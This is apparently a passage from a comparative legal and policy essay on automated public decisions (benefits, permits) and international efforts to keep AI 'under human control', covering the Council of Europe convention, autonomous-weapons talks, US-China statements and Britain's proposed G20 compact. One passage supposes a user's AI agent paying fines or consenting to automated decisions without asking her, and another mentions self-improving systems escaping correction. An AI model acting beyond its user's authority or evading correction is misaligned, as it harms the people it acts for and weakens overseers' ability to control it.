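Current rules treat this easy case rather awkwardly. German towns usually have discretion over such uses of a street, so section 35a would rule out a fully automated permit. Italy's Law 132 would require an official if the software counts as AI. For some business activities, though, Italy has removed the decision. Galetta and D'Ancona describe how the owner declares that she meets the conditions, and the office's system checks that the declaration is complete and automatically issues a receipt. The EU's AI Act does not list business permits as high-risk. In the preamble to its 2026 amendments,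 the EU acknowledges that biased tools for assessing permit applications can shut groups out of public services, but the remedy it offers is permission to process sensitive data to correct the bias.

A language model would be well suited to reading George Eldridge's disability benefit file, which contained medical reports and letters. Powell's view that such reports make a prior hearing unnecessary extends easily to a model that reads them as accurately as the agency's staff.

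The agency would first have to know how accurate that is. The two sides in Eldridge's case could not agree on an error rate. An agency could measure errors better by rechecking a random sample of terminations, including those of people who never appealed, and by reporting error rates for chronic anxiety separately from those for back problems. Even an accurate model might not replace the human check, which paid for itself in the earlier example once $40,000 was at stake.

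Deciding whether Eldridge could work partly meant judging how far to believe his account of himself, so the argument from recognition requires a person to decide. The narrower reading of dignity would let a model draft the decision if, before payments stopped, he received the reasons and could reply to someone able to change the result. Under *Mathews*, he could respond in writing before payments stopped and have a hearing afterwards. This timing could matter more than who decides, since the Eldridges lost their home in the interval.

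In China, the statutory duty to hear a person's defence applies to penalties, and ending a benefit is not a penalty, so a claimant would have to rely on the line of rulings that began with Tian Yong. Scholars such as Li Qing would also want the legislature to authorise the system before it could take anything away.

Under current European law, an agency would need a statute that permits both the automated decision and the use of health data. The European Commission's draft would classify the model as high-risk even if it only recommended ending the benefit. An American federal agency would have to treat the model as high-impact if its output was a principal basis for the decision.

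The warehouse worker might have an AI agent on her own phone. It could fill in the housing form, notice that the form covers only one month's pay, attach a year of payslips and contest the refusal the same evening. The rules on automated decisions mostly cover the authority's machines. By analogy with the Commission's draft, her agent would not be high-risk. The draft excludes tools that help job applicants improve a CV or find a vacancy, because the applicant, not the employer, controls them.

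Due process supports such help. *Goldberg* let welfare recipients bring a lawyer, and Judge Winmill ordered Idaho to find a competent helper for people facing a cut in benefits. Most debt defendants in Los Angeles never respond to the claim against them, and an agent that answered for them would expose many unjustified judgments. Such agents would also make rights to appeal more expensive to provide. An agency that receives ten times as many appeals will probably use a model to answer them, and *Mathews* allows it to take the expense into account.

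A claimant's AI agent and an office's automated system might settle a claim without the claimant or an official reading the file. Waldron defended hearings because they treat a person as having a view of her own. A lawyer may speak for a client, but only after hearing what the client wants to say. An AI agent that uses a claimant's bank statements to write the most effective hardship letter may win her the benefit without conveying her view. She can reasonably care more about getting the money than about being heard, but the dignity argument would still oppose an office that accepted letters only from agents or refused to let her correct what her agent had written.

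Chinese officials would want to know whom the agent represents, since business registration in China already uses face recognition to tie an application to a person. The greater danger for the user is what the agent might accept on her behalf. The Xi'an court treated a driver who had paid through the app as having accepted the facts. If a user's agent pays a parking fine within seconds to get a discount, it may concede a violation she never committed. In Europe, an agent that clicks through a company's form might likewise agree to a solely automated decision, although Article 22 requires the user's explicit consent. It is doubtful whether a general instruction to "deal with my paperwork" is explicit enough. An agent would be safer if it asked the user before paying, consenting or withdrawing an objection.

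## Whether the differences hinder international agreement

Almost all heads of government can say that AI must stay under human control. Suppose the United States, China and Germany signed a treaty applying this principle to decisions about public benefits. An American agency might comply by measuring its software's errors and keeping the power to switch it off. A Chinese authority might name the organ responsible for the program. A German lawyer who thinks dignity requires recognition by another person would say that neither had complied.

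A disagreement over what "human control" means would go unnoticed when states signed an agreement and surface years later, when one accused another of a breach. By then, each would have organized its agencies around its own interpretation. The phrase might also exclude very little, since the health codes in Henan were under human control when officials turned the depositors' codes red.

One reply to the view that these differences hinder international agreement is that people can accept the same result without agreeing on the theory behind it. In 1995 the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein called such agreements "incompletely theorised". For example, two legislators can vote for the same law protecting a species, one because he believes nature is sacred and the other because the species might yield a medicine. The French philosopher Jacques Maritain, who worked with UNESCO on human rights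 in the 1940s, told a similar story about people who agreed on a list of rights on condition that nobody asked them why. McCrudden's history of dignity suggests that the word helped the drafters of the Universal Declaration because each could supply their own theory of it.

Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas brought Sunstein's idea into AI policy in *Bridging the Gap* (2021) to help experts who worry about present harms work with those who worry about the distant future. Applying the idea to rival states extends it further, though Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues had already come close to doing so in *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (2020). They argued that mistrust and misunderstanding between East Asia and the West often hinder cooperation more than real disagreement about values does, and that governments can cooperate on practical questions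 without settling the philosophical ones.

Sunstein distinguishes agreement on a particular result from agreement on an abstract principle. People can settle a particular result even when their reasons differ, but if they agree only on a principle, such as a constitutional guarantee of equality, they are left to dispute every application. "Human control" is an abstract principle, so the pessimists are probably right about the phrase itself, though they may still be wrong about narrower rules.

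Talks can also fail for reasons other than law, such as rivalry or commercial interest. If legal tradition drives a government's position, states with similar constitutions should take similar positions, and a change of government should not matter much. If rivalry drives it, the position should depend on the state's weapons and chips. If commercial interest drives it, the effect should appear in the government's position on clauses about companies, trade secrets and inspections, even if its own law already regulates companies.

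### A treaty with dignity in it

In 2024 the Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, produced the first binding treaty on AI, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. The EU and eleven non-member states, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel, took part in the negotiations, but China did not.

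Article 7 of the Council of Europe's AI convention obliges each party to "adopt or maintain" measures to respect human dignity and individual autonomy. The explanatory report adds that AI should not reduce people to "mere data points", which is very close to the German object formula. The word "dignity" evidently did not deter the United States, which signed on the first day, 5 September 2024, together with the EU, Britain, Israel and six smaller European states. Canada, Japan and Switzerland signed in 2025.

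The clause was easier to agree on because it requires little. The word "maintain" lets a government cite laws it already has, and the convention creates no court, so the parties report to one another and negotiate over disputes. The convention requires effective procedural safeguards for people whose human rights an AI system significantly affects. Its explanatory report gives human review, before or after the decision, as an example. This leaves open the point on which the strong reading of dignity differs from Martini and Nink's, so German lawyers on either side could support the text.

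The hard bargaining was over whether the convention should cover companies. The American delegation wanted it to cover only public authorities. Under the compromise in Article 3, the convention applies in full to public authorities and to private firms acting for them. For other private firms, a party must address the risks, but it may choose between applying the convention's main chapters and taking "other appropriate measures". Each party declares its choice and can change it later.

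American constitutional law does not fully explain this. The Fourteenth Amendment binds states and not private landlords, but a treaty can oblige governments to legislate about companies, and the United States has pushed for such treaties when they suited its firms. In the 1990s it campaigned for an OECD convention that requires governments to punish companies for bribing foreign officials, because American companies already faced such a law and their competitors did not.

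According to press reports during the talks, Britain and Canada also sided with the United States, though both had data protection laws that covered companies. Commercial interest explains their position better than legal tradition, but the two governments may have just wanted a text that Washington would sign. Their declarations will be better evidence, because if either country chooses "other appropriate measures" when its own law would let it apply the whole convention to companies, legal tradition cannot be the reason.

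Rivalry had little effect on the convention, which exempts activities that protect national security and excludes national defence. China could join only if all the existing parties agreed. The convention binds only states that ratify it, and it needed five ratifications, including three from Council members, to take effect. The United States is unlikely to ratify it while President Trump opposes global rules on AI.

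### Who decides to kill

The argument from dignity has met the most resistance in national defence. Since 2014, states have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary bombs. In 2013, Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on unlawful killings, had told the Human Rights Council that a machine should not have the power of life and death over people, even if it could obey the laws of war. His argument has the same form as the one about the correctly refused housing claim, because even if the person killed was a lawful target, nobody considered whether he should die.

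Campaigners turned the argument into a demand for "meaningful human control". The United States prefers the wording of a 2012 Pentagon directive, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". If a drone searches an area for an hour and attacks any radar it finds, the commander who chose the area, the hour and the type of target has exercised judgment, and American officials could call that appropriate. If the drone searched for people instead, under Heyns's argument someone would have to decide about each of them.

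American diplomats have added that automation can make attacks more precise and spare civilians, and that the right amount of human judgment depends on the circumstances. This is close to the reasoning of *Mathews*, and it is the best evidence from these negotiations that legal habits shape a state's position. However, a country with the most advanced weapons would want a flexible standard regardless of how its courts had ruled on due process.

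If constitutions decided countries' positions, Russia and Israel would back the campaigners and the Philippines might hesitate. Russia's constitution says that the state protects human dignity and that nothing may justify diminishing it, which is as absolute as the German text. Israel has had a Basic Law on human dignity since 1992. The Philippines took its due process clause from the United States, although its constitution also values dignity.

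Arms and security interests predict countries' votes on autonomous weapons far better than their legal traditions do. In November 2023, a UN committee passed a resolution on these weapons by 164 votes to five, with eight abstentions, according to Breaking Defense. Russia opposed it and Israel abstained, while the Philippines has long supported a treaty. The United States voted in favour, but it gave up little by doing so because the resolution did not start treaty negotiations. Russia's vote is imperfect evidence, because its constitution protects dignity but its courts have not developed the principle as German courts have.

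China also abstained. It has supported a ban in principle, but it counts a weapon as autonomous only if it has no human oversight and cannot be shut off once it is running. Few armies would want such a weapon, so the ban China supports would forbid almost nothing its forces might build. This is a strong example of the pessimists' point that shared words can hide a dispute about scope. But the definition does not seem to draw on Chinese administrative law.

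The Geneva talks have produced one agreement of the kind Sunstein describes. In 2019 the states, including the United States, Russia and China, adopted eleven guiding principles by consensus, though the principles do not ban any weapon. Under one of them, humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot be transferred to machines. The French senators of the 1970s and China's Supreme People's Court gave much the same reason for keeping judges human.

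In November 2026 the treaty's 128 parties met to decide what should follow. Midway through the conference, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument, well over half the number of parties (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The conference still could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the failure to the United States and Russia, two countries whose legal traditions have little in common. Because the parties decide by consensus, a few states with a strong military interest can block all the others.

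The same forum did reach agreement on a narrower subject in 1995, when it banned laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. No army yet depended on these weapons, and the United States, Russia and China all eventually joined the ban. The delegates did not need to agree on why it is wrong to blind a soldier whom the law allows you to shoot. A ban on machines that select and attack people without a human decision would be about as easy to write, but the forum has probably not agreed on one because several armies now expect to need such machines.

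### What Washington and Beijing agreed

China and the United States have reached one specific agreement on human control. In Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House statement in Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024). GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* reports that China had resisted a public declaration until then.

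The sentence covers one decision, and a breach would be fairly easy to describe, though not necessarily to detect. Neither government had to explain whether humans should decide because they are accountable, because machines make mistakes or because mass killing by software offends dignity. The agreement also required little of either government. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that it did not come from any fear that either side was about to hand control of its arsenal to AI (in The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024)). He presented it as proof that the two countries could manage a risk while competing. Rivals have a common interest in avoiding an accidental nuclear war, so rivalry can help produce an agreement as well as prevent one.

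The 2026 statements are broader and looser. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), a report by Tsinghua University's research centre CISS. When they met at the White House in September, Xi asked for AI to remain under human control and Trump resisted curbs on it (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026). The White House then promised that the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

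Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should be involved in military AI decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes several of his statements, which are inconsistent.

| Who, and when | Decisions covered | What the human must do |
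|---|---|---|
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | Using nuclear weapons | Control the decision |
| Bessent, November 2026 | "Any military decisions" that AI makes | Be involved |
| Bessent, in the same interview | Launching a "major military operation" | Be involved |
| Xi, November 2026, in the Chinese account | All AI | Keep it under control |

If a general orders an offensive and software then picks every target, a human was involved in launching a major operation but not in choosing any of the targets. Bessent's two versions therefore differ on most of what military AI does. "Involved" is also a weak word, because it covers an officer who approves software's recommendations in seconds. The South China Morning Post reported that the US military used a system called Maven in the war with Iran to analyse data and recommend possible operations.

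The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi saying that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it always remains under human control. It mentions no military agreement and no remarks by Trump on AI. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. The two sides may not even use the same term for the technology. In September the White House said that the leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026), but in November Xinhua was still writing "artificial intelligence".

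Rivalry between the US and China explains the difficulty of reaching agreement better than their legal differences do. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists AI chips and export controls among the unresolved disputes. Bessent insisted that the understanding had "nothing to do with competition", but neither side has published a text, which makes his claim harder to believe.

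The United States and China also both declined to join a declaration on responsible military AI at a summit in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. China used the summit to present its concept of "human-centered" military AI, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. The size of their armies explains the shared refusal more easily than legal tradition does, since the two states have opposite views of courts, rights and officials. Records of their bilateral dialogue would help to settle whether legal differences matter. They do if the delegations are arguing over which decisions need a human and one side cites its own law, but not if the issue of chips keeps them from getting to definitions.

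### China's initiative and who controls the controllers

Xi had used almost the same words three years earlier in the Global AI Governance Initiative, which he announced in Beijing in October 2023. It calls for AI that "always remains under human control" and that people can review, monitor and trace. It calls on states to put people at the centre, aim at the wellbeing of humanity, respect one another's sovereignty, and follow local law when they supply AI abroad. It also gives every country an equal right to develop the technology, whatever its social system.

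Together, these clauses make human control a domestic matter for each state. A Chinese authority satisfies the initiative if it answers to its own superiors for its software, and foreign governments have no standing to complain. This fits the Chinese argument from lawful administration, but it would also suit any government that dislikes outside scrutiny, whatever its administrative law.

Other passages are plainly about trade. The initiative opposes exclusive groups, technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. The United States had announced tighter controls on chip exports to China the day before. Beijing's demands when it has to choose could show which motive matters more. If China would give up stronger language on human control in return for looser export controls, it is using that language to bargain.

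Some Chinese scholars express more optimism about shared values than their government does in its text. In *The Alignment of Values*, Zhao and Ren (2025) argue that human dignity can serve as a universal basis for governing AI. They blame the fragmentation of international rules on politicised cooperation, closed technical dialogues in the US and Europe, and American sanctions against Chinese AI companies. Their account of the politics fits the record of the past three years, but their proposal is weaker because the Chinese constitution's phrase for dignity is close in meaning to honour and reputation. German and Chinese judges would therefore interpret a treaty based on dignity differently.

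### Britain's compact

The Manchester Compact is currently a proposal, which Britain hopes to conclude during its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States, China and Russia. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), its core principle is that humans always retain control over AI systems. Under this principle are four "guardrails": AI does what people want and they can step in when it goes wrong; developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts can check them; and the technology serves the public good.

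Burnham is worried about AI that improves itself without human direction, not about who decides a housing claim. "Control" here means the ability to notice when a system goes wrong and correct it, which is human oversight in the sense of the EU's AI Act. Britain relaxed its rule on solely automated decisions in the same year. That does not contradict this kind of control, because an office can let software make every refusal and still be able to switch it off.

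The legal traditions should be less of an obstacle to agreement on keeping systems correctable by people than to agreement on anything else. Given what a runaway system might do, someone who cares only about error and cost has strong reason to want one that people can correct, and so does someone who wants an identifiable organ to answer for the system.

The difficulty lies in the middle guardrails, openness and outside checks, which would oblige companies to reveal information that they and their governments regard as valuable. Trump said in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Burnham, by contrast, wants governments rather than technology companies to take the biggest decisions about AI, as Koopman (2026) reports in *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency*.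 China proposed the principle itself and might accept it at once, but then refuse foreign inspectors on grounds of sovereignty.

*Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes Burnham as pitching Britain as an honest broker, and *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that he puts an international agreement ahead of a British statute. Britain's record as a broker is mixed. In November 2023 it persuaded the United States, China and the EU to sign the Bletchley Declaration, which lists "appropriate human oversight" among the matters to address. Fifteen months later, at a summit in Paris, China, France and India signed a statement on inclusive AI, but the United States and Britain refused. The two groups did not split over the differences between dignity, due process and lawful administration.

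If the drafts become public, they will help show why countries disagree. Objections to the word "control" would suggest a disagreement about ideas. Objections to the clause on independent experts would suggest commercial motives if they come from every country with a large AI developer, and rivalry if they come only from the two that fear each other's inspectors. Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami in mid-December, so the first reactions should come soon.

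### Rules that crossed without a treaty

Meanwhile, similar rules have spread between rival countries with hardly any negotiation. China's right to refuse automated decisions resembles Article 22, and the eleven systems in Ferrari Zumbini's study share a core of safeguards, though that core is thinner than it first appears. In 2019 the G20, including the United States, China and Russia, endorsed principles that asked developers to provide safeguards such as a "capacity for human determination". In 2021 UNESCO's members, which then included China but not the United States, adopted a recommendation that, as a rule, people should not leave life and death decisions to AI.

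This supports ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues against the view that Chinese and Western values are too far apart for common rules. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because a government can copy a provision and change how it works.

Brazil shows most clearly that a constitutional commitment to dignity and a data protection law modelled on Europe's do not guarantee human review of automated decisions when it would cost companies money. The constitution names human dignity as a foundation of the republic, and the 2018 data protection law, which closely follows the GDPR, gave people a right to have a solely automated decision reviewed by a natural person. A later change removed the requirement that the reviewer be a natural person. Congress tried to restore it in 2019, but President Bolsonaro vetoed the provision, saying it would make many companies' business models unworkable, especially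 those of start-ups. Brazilians can still ask for a review, but software may carry it out.

Since 2024, South Korea has allowed people to refuse or question fully automated decisions. Trade may have encouraged this rule, since the EU lets personal data flow freely only to countries whose data protection it considers essentially equivalent, and South Korea gained that status in 2021. Trade cannot explain China's rule in the same way, because China does not have that status.

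*Human Rights & Artificial Intelligence* (Dignum, Carli and Tang, 2025), a background paper for a meeting of Asian and European governments, finds comprehensive and enforceable rules in Europe and a patchwork in Asia, but concludes that the risks are shared and the challenges convergent. It finds that remedies, which a refused applicant would rely on, are fragmented in both regions. Testing whether the convergence is real would require counting how often people in each country challenge an automated decision and win.

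The negotiations have so far tested the three traditions rather little, because the talks have concerned weapons and runaway systems. A rule about how authorities treat people would test them more. A treaty could, for example, provide that no authority may stop a benefit until an official with the power to change the decision has read the recipient's reply. That rule would be as specific as the Lima sentence, and each tradition could find its own reason to support it. But none of the three now guarantees this for every benefit, so all would have to change their law. An American objection to such a rule could well come from the courts' idea of due process as much as from an industry or the military.
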